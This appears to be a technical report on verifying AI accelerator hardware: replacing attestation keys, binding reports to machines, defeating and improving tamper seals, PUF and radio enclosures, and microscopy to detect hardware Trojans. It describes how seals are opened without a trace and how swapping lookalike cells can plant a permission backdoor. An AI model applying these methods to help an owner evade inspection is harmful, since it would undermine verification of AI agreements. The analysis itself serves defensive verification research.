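An inspection of the chip alone can detect circuit edits, microprobing, most openings of the package, and permanent changes to fuses. If the inspector also opens the server and reads its storage chips directly, the inspection can detect any altered firmware, replaced part or interposer that is still there. The verifier can detect attacks that the owner has finished and cleaned up only if it prepared the server beforehand.

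The simplest preparation is to seal each memory module to its slot. Inserting an interposer requires removing a module, so TEE.fail and DDRop would then leave a mark, provided the owner cannot open the seal and restore it. An accelerator's own high-speed memory usually sits inside the same package as the processor, so the exposed slots mostly belong to the server's central processor. These slots matter because Nvidia's protection depends on that processor's TEE. With a seal on the whole server, voltage faults and power measurements that need wires on the board would also leave a mark, but the seal would not stop someone from holding an antenna outside the case. Because memory modules fail, the verifier would need a representative present whenever a technician replaced one.

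A seal cannot help if the owner copied the key before the inspector applied it. The verifier therefore also needs a way to replace keys. *SGX.fail* credits Intel's SGX with procedures for recovering trust after a compromise, and Sakurai mentions a factory reset that an organisation can use when it installs a machine. A verifier could combine these steps in one visit:

1. Check the slots and the board for anything that should not be there.
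2. Install the approved firmware directly.
3. Have the machine generate new keys, and record the public halves.
4. Seal the slots and the case before the owner is alone with the machine again.

Copies of the old keys would then be useless, and the owner would have to break a seal to copy the new ones with an interposer. Replacing the keys before sealing the slots would gain little, because on WireTap's timing the owner could have the new key within 45 minutes. Replacement also doesn't work when the attacker has the root secret. Once an attacker has extracted that secret from a Milan processor's fuses, the processor has no deeper secret from which to derive new keys, so a verifier would have to stop accepting its reports.

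Binding each report to one machine limits what the owner can do with a stolen key. Sakurai's mechanism uses the unique identifier that the manufacturer ties to each processor's keys. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier, and whoever receives an attestation checks that its identifier matches the certificate, which took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The owner could not use a key stolen from server A to forge a report for server B, so they would need to steal a key from every server they wanted to hide. But a report forged with A's key still carries A's identifier and matches A's certificate, so the check does not reveal the theft.

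It also helps against reports that are genuine but come from the wrong machine, as with the borrowed Nvidia attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation to prove which software is at the other end. An attacker could silently divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A verifier of AI chips would need a list showing which accelerator belongs in which server, and attestation reports that identify both.

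The owner should not sign that list. Intel's draft format allows someone else to issue an endorsement, so the verifier could sign one for each machine after inspecting and sealing it. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, although Intel's tool defaults to five years. A verifier could let each endorsement expire when the next inspection is due. Sakurai describes a similar existing project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their physical locations. Registration can involve members witnessing the machine in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers this costly compared with letting each organisation vouch for its own machines, but two rival governments would have good reason to pay for it.

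A lasting defense against interposers requires different processors. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. Intel dropped this for servers, where it wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. It has indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption on existing chips. Sakurai does not think it is realistic to wait for a hardware fix. A smaller change would be to keep the attestation key off the memory bus. Intel's scheme puts this key in main memory, whereas AMD's security controller signs reports itself. Chuang and colleagues took keys from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine, but they do not report taking the controller's attestation key.

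Seals and registers do nothing against an attack like Mior, which the owner can carry out over the ordinary management connection. Against such attacks, the verifier depends on the manufacturer to find and fix flaws, and on being able to refuse reports from any chip without the fix.

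## Whether seals and enclosures can be opened without a trace

A seal on a memory slot or a server lid reveals tampering by the owner only if the owner cannot open it and restore it to its original state. Shavit's case for later inspections assumes that hiding the signs of tampering is nearly impossible. Researchers have tested this assumption hundreds of times on ordinary seals, and it has often proved false.

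### The Los Alamos tests

From the 1990s, Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that tried to open and reclose seals without an inspector noticing. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* covers 94 designs, most of them widely used in industry and the US government. The designs ranged from adhesive tape to metal cables and bolts, and three were electronic. A seal counted as defeated if someone reached what it protected and left no evidence that the inspection procedure for that seal would detect. One well-practised person carried out each attack, using low-tech methods and tools that the public can easily get.

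The team defeated all 94 seals, in 132 ways. The quickest defeat took three seconds and the slowest about two hours, with an average of 4.3 minutes. Expensive seals were hardly any better than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.08, and each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than one second on average.

In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) added 198 seals and again defeated every one with low-tech methods. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, has the fullest results. By then they had studied 244 seals in detail, with prices that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. The fastest attack on each seal took a mean of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. The earlier average of 4.3 minutes covered every attack, not just the fastest, so the drop doesn't mean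 that seals got worse. The median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes, though becoming proficient at it often took much longer. The correlation with price was still only 0.10.

Johnston and Warner report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that 19% of the 244 seals had a role in nuclear safeguards. They don't name these seals, so it is unclear how any particular model used by nuclear inspectors performed. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* describes existing seals as quick and easy to defeat, and makes no exception for safeguards seals.

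Tamper-evidence is supposed to make an attack more expensive by adding $r$, the cost of restoring each device's appearance, but for a typical seal of that period $r$ was close to zero. An owner who had to open 5,000 seals would need one practised person for about 117 hours, or three working weeks, at 1.4 minutes per seal. Repeating an attack on another seal of the same design cost 62 cents on average, so the materials would come to about $3,100.

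The studies report times and costs, but not how often a practised attacker makes a mistake. This matters to a verifier because even a small share of visible mistakes could expose the owner. The seals are also 20 to 30 years old, and the team that defeated them later proposed replacements. On the other hand, the attackers deliberately used simple tools, and a state would have no reason to limit itself in that way.

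### Fooling the inspector

Johnston and Warner explain the results by saying that defeating seals is "mostly about fooling people, not defeating hardware". Unlike a safe, which has to withstand a burglar's tools, a seal only has to look wrong to an inspector after someone has opened it, and most inspectors don't know what to look for. A counterfeit seal only has to match the features that the inspector checks.

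At a 2006 symposium on security seals, 71 tamper-detection experts tried to identify tampering in consumer packaging, and their answers were statistically no better than random guessing. A college student on Johnston's team had done the tampering, using only low-tech methods. Packaging is not the same as a security seal, but the experts knew they were looking for tampering.

Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of their attacks on seals, more often by changing how people install and inspect the seal than by changing the seal itself. For another 27%, countermeasures were feasible but harder or more expensive. Inspectors need to know the most likely attacks on the seal they are checking, which takes substantial training and practice with many samples of attacked seals. Many seal users are unwilling or unable to pay for this.

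A government checking compliance with an AI agreement would have more at stake than a shipping company, and Shavit's proposed inspection rate would leave plenty of time to examine seals carefully. Johnston and Warner consider a seal no better than the procedures for buying, storing, installing and disposing of it, so the verifier would also have to control the seals from purchase to disposal. An owner who can get spare seals or study used ones has an advantage in defeating them.

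### Random patterns and safeguards seals

Inspectors can detect tampering by eye more reliably if they have an exact record to compare with the seal. The verifier can use a seal with a random pattern that is hard to copy, photograph it at installation, and compare the photograph with the seal at the next visit. MIRI's resin full of reflective particles is one such seal. Johnston and Warner propose another, a box of beads that an inspector checks with a blink comparator, which switches rapidly between the old and new pictures so that anything that has moved seems to jump. They describe the seal as difficult to defeat but report no attempts to defeat it.

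The IAEA has long used random patterns in nuclear safeguards. Its traditional metal seal has unique marks on the inside, which staff record before issuing it. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters for comparison. Another type uses a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern that the inspector can photograph and check on the spot. The agency also has electronic seals that pass light through a fibre loop and log each time somebody opens or closes it.

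For AI servers, a seal that inspectors can check on the spot would be more practical than one that must be sent to a laboratory, because technicians open servers much more often than anyone opens a store of nuclear material. The verifier also has to protect the stored pictures and the camera, because the comparison is worthless if the owner can alter either.

### Seals that begin with a secret

Johnston and colleagues think conventional seals have a fundamental design flaw: they must preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, and in the meantime the attacker can hide it, erase it or fit a fresh seal. Their alternative, an "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret from the moment of installation and erases it when someone opens the container. The inspector checks whether the secret is still there. After an intrusion, the attacker has no mark to repair, and a counterfeit seal is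 useless without the secret.

One of their five prototypes, the Time Trap, is a small electronic device that sits inside the container and needs about $8 of parts. When someone switches it on, it chooses a secret key $K$. In each minute $t$ it then computes a short code

$$h_t = H(K, t)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. When the sensors detect an opening, the device erases $K$ within microseconds and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. The verifier has a copy of $K$ and can calculate the correct code for the moment when the inspector opened the container. An intruder who opened it last week has seen only last week's code, and nobody can work out today's code from that.

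The prototype's code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. An owner who had to guess the codes for ten seals would have almost no chance of getting them all right, and a longer code would make even one guess very unlikely to succeed. The seal also lets headquarters check on the inspectors. If they aren't told the correct code in advance, they can report it only by examining the seal.

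An anti-evidence seal has the same weaknesses as other tamper-responding devices. Johnston and Warner list battery life, false alarms, the choice of sensors and the possibility that an attacker gets past those sensors. An inspector cannot reliably distinguish a dead battery from tampering. A state could also try to read the seal's secret without setting off the sensors, just as it might with a bank security module. That should be much harder than repairing a piece of tape, but the prototypes have no comparable record under attack. Johnston and colleagues describe their own security ratings for the prototypes as speculation.

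### Enclosures whose walls supply the key

An enclosure based on a PUF uses the same principle without a battery. Its wall is a thin foil with two layers of electrodes that cross each other. The capacitance between each pair depends on tiny variations in manufacturing. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures these values, corrects small errors and derives a key that unlocks the device's firmware and other secrets. No copy of the key exists in memory while the power is off. If someone drills through the wall during that time, the circuit measures different values at the next start and derives the wrong key.

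*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an envelope of this kind presented in 2018. The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 cm, is about 0.3 mm thick and has 16 electrodes in each layer. A hole 0.3 mm wide destroys two electrodes, which removes 80 of the 560 bits of randomness in the measurements.

The 2018 envelope needed a special manufacturing process. In 2019, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, presented a 14 by 14 cm cover made with standard technology for flexible circuit boards. They measured 115 covers and carried out seven drilling tests. These four show the range of results:

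| Damage to the cover | Measurements that changed, out of 128 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 | Broken electrodes detected, key lost |
| One 0.3 mm hole near the middle of an electrode | 47 | Broken electrodes detected, key lost |
| One 5 mm hole, then repaired | 18 | Alarm from a second type of measurement, key less well protected |
| One 0.3 mm hole, then repaired | 8 | Alarm from a second type of measurement, key poorly protected |

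Each measurement contributes at least 3.46 bits that an attacker cannot predict. An attacker who has destroyed $k$ of them and knows all the others therefore has to search about

$$2^{3.46k}$$

possibilities to recover the key. Immler and colleagues expect a hole without repairs to destroy at least 23 measurements, which gives $2^{80}$ possibilities, too many to search in practice. After the repair of the 5 mm hole, the figure was $2^{62}$, which they no longer consider out of reach. After the repair of the small hole it was $2^{28}$, or roughly 200 million, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

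In both repaired covers, a separate measurement of the total capacitance would still have raised an alarm. An alarm is a weaker defence than losing the key, because an attacker might find a way to disable it but could not restore a key that no longer exists. The researchers had to switch off the integrity check to continue their tests. Immler and colleagues think it would be challenging to disable the alarm without damaging the cover further, because the detection takes place inside a complex chip.

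The team also made the repairs easier than they would be for a real attacker, by doing part of the work from inside before mounting the cover and by opening the target chip beforehand. A single 0.3 mm hole is probably too small to be useful, so a real attack would need several of them or one hole of 3 to 6 mm. However, the tests may also understate what an attacker could do, because the team lacked the equipment to test a more elaborate type of repair and considered only holes at least 0.3 mm wide. X-ray images did not reveal the values from which the key is derived.

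The error correction also lets a certain amount of drilling go undetected. The device has to derive the same key every time it starts, even though the measurements drift with temperature, so the correction must tolerate small changes, whether they come from heat, noise or drilling. Immler and colleagues tested covers from −20 °C to 60 °C and chose their tolerances accordingly.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated the limits of this trade-off. In one practical scenario, a wall with three bits per measured cell needs at least 459 cells for the usual 128-bit security level, at which an attacker has to try about $2^{128}$ keys. They showed that 1,400 cells are enough if the attack destroys 18% of the cells and the attacker sees only the digitised measurements, or 36% if the attacker sees the raw ones. They also proved that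 earlier methods of deriving the key cannot reach the required level without leaking information through the error-correction data. The drilling results above therefore somewhat overstate the key's security, although a larger wall should have room for more cells.

A PUF wall alone also gives no protection while the device is running and the key is in use. The cover therefore has extra sensors for that period. Petrie and Aarne also suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires carrying the key without first destroying the wall.

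This design is useful to a verifier because an attacker can't easily hide a break-in. Restoring dozens of electrical values that the attacker never knew is much harder than mending a wall so that it looks right to a person. The drawback is that nobody else can open the enclosure either. Immler and colleagues did not design their unit for servicing, even by its legitimate owner.

### Watching the inside by radio

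Technicians need to be able to open a server, and radio monitoring allows this. Two antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal that bounces off everything in it. Moving a cable, lifting the lid or inserting a tool changes the echoes. After an authorised repair, someone can simply record a new reference signal. In simplified form, the reading at time $t$ is

$$R_t = R_0 + D_t + A_t + N_t$$

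where $R_0$ is the reference, $D_t$ the drift from heat and moving fans, $A_t$ the effect of an attack and $N_t$ the noise. The system raises an alarm if $R_t$ is too far from $R_0$. A low threshold catches small intrusions but also sets off alarms when the fans speed up.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested a radio-based tamper detection system for ten days in a working rack server while they varied its computing load. A robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 mm thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 mm, at 117 positions. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each. There were no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to avoid them. In practice, an operator would have to set the threshold without knowing how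 the readings would vary over the following months.

Coverage was also uneven. The signal was strong at 117 of the roughly 170 positions the robot could reach in the server. In the remaining area the needle had little effect, and the researchers expect poor coverage of the underside of the main board too. More antennas would improve coverage. The researchers tested only metal needles, left the measuring equipment outside the case, and did not expose the server to the temperatures and shocks of shipping.

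The first design also assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues doubt this in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), because a determined attacker could build a copy of the server and practise on it. They add a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which can switch between two states. The attacker doesn't know the current setting, so practising on a copy is less useful.

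The team tested the system in a desktop computer by inserting a needle 0.3 mm thick at 250 positions. With a radio bandwidth of 7 GHz, the system missed no insertions, but such a wide band could conflict with radio regulations. With a bandwidth of 20 MHz, it missed 77% of them. Detection also depended heavily on the panel's settings. With random settings, the share missed at one frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The team found a way to search for better settings without simulating attacks.

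The method can cover a whole room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023) describes a version for parties that distrust each other, in which mirrors turn to random positions so that the room's owner cannot prepare a false reading. In the field test, researchers placed barrels in a container with 20 mirrors. Moving a barrel by a few millimetres changed the signal noticeably, according to the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer*. But the barrels otherwise stood still, and measurements would be much noisier in a data hall full of fans and people replacing parts.

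Radio monitoring needs power, and Staat and colleagues would treat even a short interruption as tampering. It therefore works as an alarm that keeps a record, and someone has to investigate every gap in that record.

### Forging seals across a data centre

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that older seals have a poor record and that some from the Cold War can apparently be broken. They argue that an owner would probably struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. They would also combine several kinds of seal and barrier.

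If one person can forge 5,000 ordinary seals in three weeks, as the Los Alamos results suggest, the amount of work would not stop the owner. The owner would more likely be caught in other ways. Someone has to take thousands of servers out of service, open them, alter them and put them back, in view of any cameras the verifier has installed. The owner's staff might talk. Over thousands of repetitions, even a skilled attacker will leave some seals looking wrong. The reply is therefore convincing for a site with trustworthy cameras and well-trained inspectors, but much weaker for one where the owner controls the cameras and has chosen the staff.

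It also assumes that the owner has to open every machine. The owner may need to steal only one attestation key, and so forge only one seal, unless the verifier binds each report to a particular machine, as Sakurai proposes.

### Chip, server or rack

An enclosure can surround anything from a single chip to a rack, and the choice affects what it protects and how often someone has to open it.

| Enclosure around | What is inside | Technology with some test results | After a fault inside |
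|---|---|---|---|
| One chip or small module | The processor, usually with its own high-speed memory | PUF covers, on small circuit boards | Replace the whole unit |
| A server | Also the central processor and its memory modules | Seals, radio monitoring | Open it with the verifier present, then reseal it or record a new reference |
| A rack | Also the fast links between accelerators in different servers | Seals, with radio tested only on a room-sized container | As for a server, but with more chips exposed |

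The manufacturer can add a chip-sized enclosure early, before the chip passes through many hands. Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker would need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to reach the chip's logic. But a chip-sized enclosure would not have stopped the TEE.fail or DDRop attacks, which used the server's memory slots. To protect against such attacks, an enclosure has to contain those slots too, so it must be at least as large as the server's main board.

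The size of an enclosure also determines which data must cross its wall, where an attacker could read or alter them unless the chip encrypts them. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting traffic to its high-speed memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load. If the enclosure surrounded a whole rack, the links inside the rack would not need encryption.

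Repairs are the main argument against large enclosures. Interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run occurred at a rate of about one per chip every five years. If one interruption in five required someone to open the enclosure, an eight-chip server would need opening about once every three years, and a 72-chip rack about three times a year. For 100,000 chips, either choice would mean about 4,000 openings a year, or 11 a day, but each opening would expose 72 chips if the enclosure held a rack and only eight if it held a server.

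At 11 openings a day, inspectors who visit only occasionally could not witness the repairs. The verifier would need staff on site, or the owner would have to leave broken machines shut until the next visit and install enough spares to replace them in the meantime.

Different parts of a server also fail at different rates and hold different secrets, which is an argument for two enclosures. The owner could keep the small processor that holds the attestation key in a PUF cover that nobody opens, and discard the whole unit if it fails. A seal or radio system around the server would protect the memory slots and cabling, and technicians could still replace a fan. Petrie and Aarne favour this layering, partly because an outer wall makes it harder to bring tools close to the inner one.

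### Prototypes for AI servers

The pieces exist separately, but progress on combining them for AI hardware has been slow. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an online analysis from around the start of 2026, projects on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the approach Petrie and Aarne describe, received about $4 million in November 2024. Developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. By the time of the analysis, no such projects were active, and the technology was not ready for use. The analysis attributes the delay to weak commercial incentives, since hardware security is expensive to develop and may bring in little revenue.

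The article names two start-ups still working on the problem. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that owners could add to existing high-performance servers. Earendil is working on hardware that would destroy itself instantly when someone tampers with it. The article found little public information about how secure either approach is. It puts the chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030 at about 50%, but describes its forecasts as largely intuitive.

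## What an inspector can see inside a chip

An inspector can check a chip for alterations at several depths. The least invasive methods take minutes and leave the chip working, while those that resolve single transistors take days and destroy it. None of them can detect an attack that doesn't alter the chip, such as copying a key through a memory slot.

How much detail an inspector needs to see depends on the size of the circuits. Process names such as "2 nm" no longer refer to a dimension on the chip. *ZTEE*, an article by the blockchain research group Flashbots on detecting sabotaged chips, reports that gates in a 2 nm process repeat every 45 nm and the finest wires every 20 nm. The leading AI chips are made with processes at or slightly behind this level.

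### From the package to the transistors

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Chip afterwards | Tampering it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light microscope or simple X-ray image | About 1 μm | Minutes | Works | Opened package, replaced part, hidden extra component |
| X-ray tomography in a laboratory | Usually 300 nm to 1 μm | Hours to days | Works, unless the machine needs a small sample | Holes, changes to the package's connections and the chip's coarser wiring |
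| Infrared imaging through the back | About 800 nm | Minutes to hours | Works | Pits in the silicon, large areas of added circuitry |
| X-ray ptychography at a synchrotron | 4 nm | 40 hours for a piece about 5 μm across | Normally destroyed | Changes to single wires and transistors |
| Electron microscopy | A few nm | One to two days for 1 to 2 mm² of one layer | Destroyed | Added or replaced gates, altered wires |

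An inspector would start with the board and the package, looking for fresh solder, a resealed package or a part that earlier photographs don't show. X-rays can then reveal an extra component under a chip or inside its package. Tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional one. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory set-up that can image features of 160 nm, which is smaller than most commercial machines can manage. That is still eight times the spacing of a chip's finest wires, but the wires in its upper layers are much thicker, so an inspector has a better chance of noticing a change there.

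The inspector can also take the cooler off an accelerator and photograph the circuit from behind in infrared light. A microscope cannot separate details much closer together than

$$d = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Silicon blocks wavelengths much shorter than 1,100 nm. With an NA of 0.7, this gives a limit of about 800 nm, or 40 times the spacing of the finest wires. Special lenses that touch the silicon do several times better, but still cannot separate those wires.

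Flashbots nevertheless consider infrared promising because it is practical for large numbers of chips. It can show where a chip has no transistors, so an inspector could look for circuitry in places that should be empty. A backdoor triggered by a particular 64-bit number needs more than 400 transistors. Advanced chips hold over 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so 400 transistors would fit in a square 2 μm on a side. That is only two or three times the width of the smallest detail an ordinary infrared microscope can resolve.

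Infrared inspection also conflicts with some tamper protection, because it needs bare silicon and a mesh or opaque coating would block the view. On AMD's Versal TR chips, for example, the sensor layer will cover the back of the chip.

X-rays can resolve far smaller features at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. In ptychography, a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs the image from the scattered X-rays. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites an earlier result with a resolution of 14.6 nm on chips made with 22 nm technology. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process, which is enough to see individual transistors.

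Large volumes of circuitry take a long time to image. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that data collection took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one. At the team's speed of about 14,000 resolution elements a second, 40 hours covers a cube only 5 μm on a side. Even at one hour per cube, imaging a block of circuitry 1 mm square and 10 μm deep would take about nine years.

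A chip may not survive such X-ray methods, even though researchers call them non-destructive. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a tabletop alternative to the synchrotron and calls it non-destructive because a laboratory can repeat the measurement, although the chip stops working during sample preparation.

The scanning electron microscope is the practical tool for imaging large areas at high resolution. An advanced one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Flashbots. The laboratory can delayer the chip, photographing each layer before removing it, and then trace the wires from one layer to the next. If it only wants to identify the gates, it can dissolve the silicon from the back and photograph the lowest layer without touching the wiring above. This is quicker but does not reveal a wire rerouted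 higher up.

Both procedures destroy the evidence. Flashbots point out that a laboratory can therefore inspect a chip only once, and that nothing in the resulting pictures identifies the chip. An owner accused of tampering could say that the pictures show a different chip, so the two sides would need to record the serial number together and watch the whole process.

### What to compare the image with

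Even a perfect image shows only what is in the chip. To find tampering, the inspector also has to know what should be there.

Tampering is easier to detect if it happens after delivery, because an inspector can compare the chip with earlier photographs or an intact chip from the same batch, and the manufacturer doesn't have to hand over its design. To cut a wire 10 nm wide in a finished chip with a focused ion beam, an attacker has to dig down to it through silicon or other wiring, and the hole is usually much wider than the wire. An inspector can therefore look for the hole, possibly with a method that leaves the chip working. A skilled attacker could refill the hole, but would have to match the original material closely enough to pass the examination.

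A factory can alter a chip while making it, without cutting a hole in it. If the factory altered only some of the chips, an inspector could still find the altered ones by comparing chips with one another. If it altered all of them, they would match, and the inspector would need a trusted copy of the layout, the drawing the factory follows to place every transistor and wire, to notice the change.

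Engineers begin with code that describes what the chip should do. Software turns this into a list of gates and connections, and then into the layout. A complete inspection would have to check every link in the chain

$$\text{chip} \leftrightarrow \text{layout} \leftrightarrow \text{circuit} \leftrightarrow \text{agreed behaviour}$$

and an image of the chip tests only the first. If the designer put a backdoor into the original code, the layout contains it too, and an honest factory will reproduce it exactly. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, accordingly treats a secure design and faithful manufacture as separate assumptions. Most published work on detecting factory-made backdoors (known as hardware Trojans) tests only the second.

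To check that a chip's layout matches its intended circuit, Baker and colleagues suggest reconstructing the circuit from the layout, as companies already do in patent disputes. The verifier could instead rerun the design software and compare the layouts. But designing one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

The last and hardest step is to examine the circuit and establish that it does nothing except what the parties agreed. Mathematical proof is possible for small, simple circuits but laborious for complex ones. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The designer could also lie about the chip's performance, which would matter under an agreement that limits computation. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing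 the chip with known devices, or scanning it to work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle.

Manufacturers have strong reasons not to disclose any of this. A layout reveals how the factory's process works, and factories use confidentiality agreements to stop designers from publishing layouts. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with openly available design information was a 130 nm one, several generations behind any current AI chip. It suggests that a factory could show the layout to a small committee, which would check that it matches both the published circuit and an image of the chip. One honest member would be enough to expose a mismatch. However, a rival government may not accept a committee chosen by the factory. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in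 leading AI chips.

### A blind test on four generations of chips

The best public test of factory inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. It used four real chips with features from 90 nm down to 28 nm. A red team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design files, and a blue team had to find them. To avoid paying for sabotaged chips, the red team changed the files after manufacture, which creates the same mismatch between file and chip that sabotage would.

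The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. In four places per chip, either the file or the chip had a working cell where the other had filler, which takes up unused space. In the other six, the file and the chip had different kinds of cell.

The blue team milled away the package from the back, dissolved the silicon and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 images, according to CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software joined the images, used the design file to locate each cell, and compared it with another of the same type.

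| Chip | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Cells wrongly flagged | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, an impressive result when only about one cell in 85,000 had been changed. The false flags were few enough for a person to check by eye, and dust or debris caused many of them. But all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, which is the closest to a modern AI chip. Puschner and colleagues thought better images and software could probably improve detection.

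### Gates that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out whether blurry pictures were really the problem. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots from behind. Averaging up to 50 examples of each type removed most of the noise. They then scored the similarity of two types as

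$$s = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of vias in both cells together and $m$ is how many of them have a counterpart in the same position. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. The number of cells it wrongly flagged as replaced fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. It rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, because the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

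Better software therefore helped, but the researchers also found pairs of cells that it cannot tell apart, because they have different functions but identical via patterns. The 28 nm library has five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one each, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. The red team had chosen its changes at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose one of these pairs.

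To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor. They swapped two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version, so that the circuit that checks whether a program has permission for an operation always gave permission. This would let ordinary software read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processors.

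A functional test could expose this backdoor, since any program that tried a forbidden operation would succeed. A backdoor that stayed inactive until it received a secret signal would be much harder to find by testing, but it would require more altered cells, which would give an inspector more to find.

Designers can prevent these swaps by leaving lookalike cells out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. Its area, timing and power use each got worse by less than 0.05%. An attacker at the factory could still insert the excluded cells, but the design would no longer contain lookalikes for them to replace. The change has to be made before manufacture, so it can't protect accelerators already in data centres.

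Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink. The average similarity between cells was 0.50 at 28 nm, against 0.35 to 0.37 in the older generations. The trend is plausible, but they had only one 28 nm library, and neither study tested anything smaller. The 4 nm X-ray image shows that a laboratory can see the transistors of a 7 nm chip, but it does not show that a laboratory can find a few altered cells among billions. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nm in which 23 chip designers tried to leave attackers no room for a backdoor. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, but the contest used only design files and no microscopy.

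The number of false flags would also grow with the size of the chip. At the improved 28 nm error rate, an AI chip with five billion cells would have about 300,000 false flags, far too many for a person to examine one by one.

A factory can also sabotage a chip without changing its layout, by altering the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. Such changes are one reason Cankaya is pessimistic about inspecting silicon. Flashbots reports that destructive methods have detected dopant changes, and Dorschel and colleagues mention techniques that make dopants visible, though applying these evenly across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive. Cankaya's pessimism is therefore reasonable for a whole accelerator but may be too strong for a small block.

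### Reading firmware without running it

An inspector can check a server's firmware without relying on the firmware's own report. Much of it sits in storage chips on the board, which the inspector can read while the processor is off:

1. Disconnect the power and attach a reader to the pins of the storage chip.
2. Copy the entire contents, including areas marked as unused.
3. Separate out the parts that legitimately differ between machines, such as serial numbers, settings and logs, and check them individually.
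4. Hash the rest and compare the result with the hash of the agreed version.

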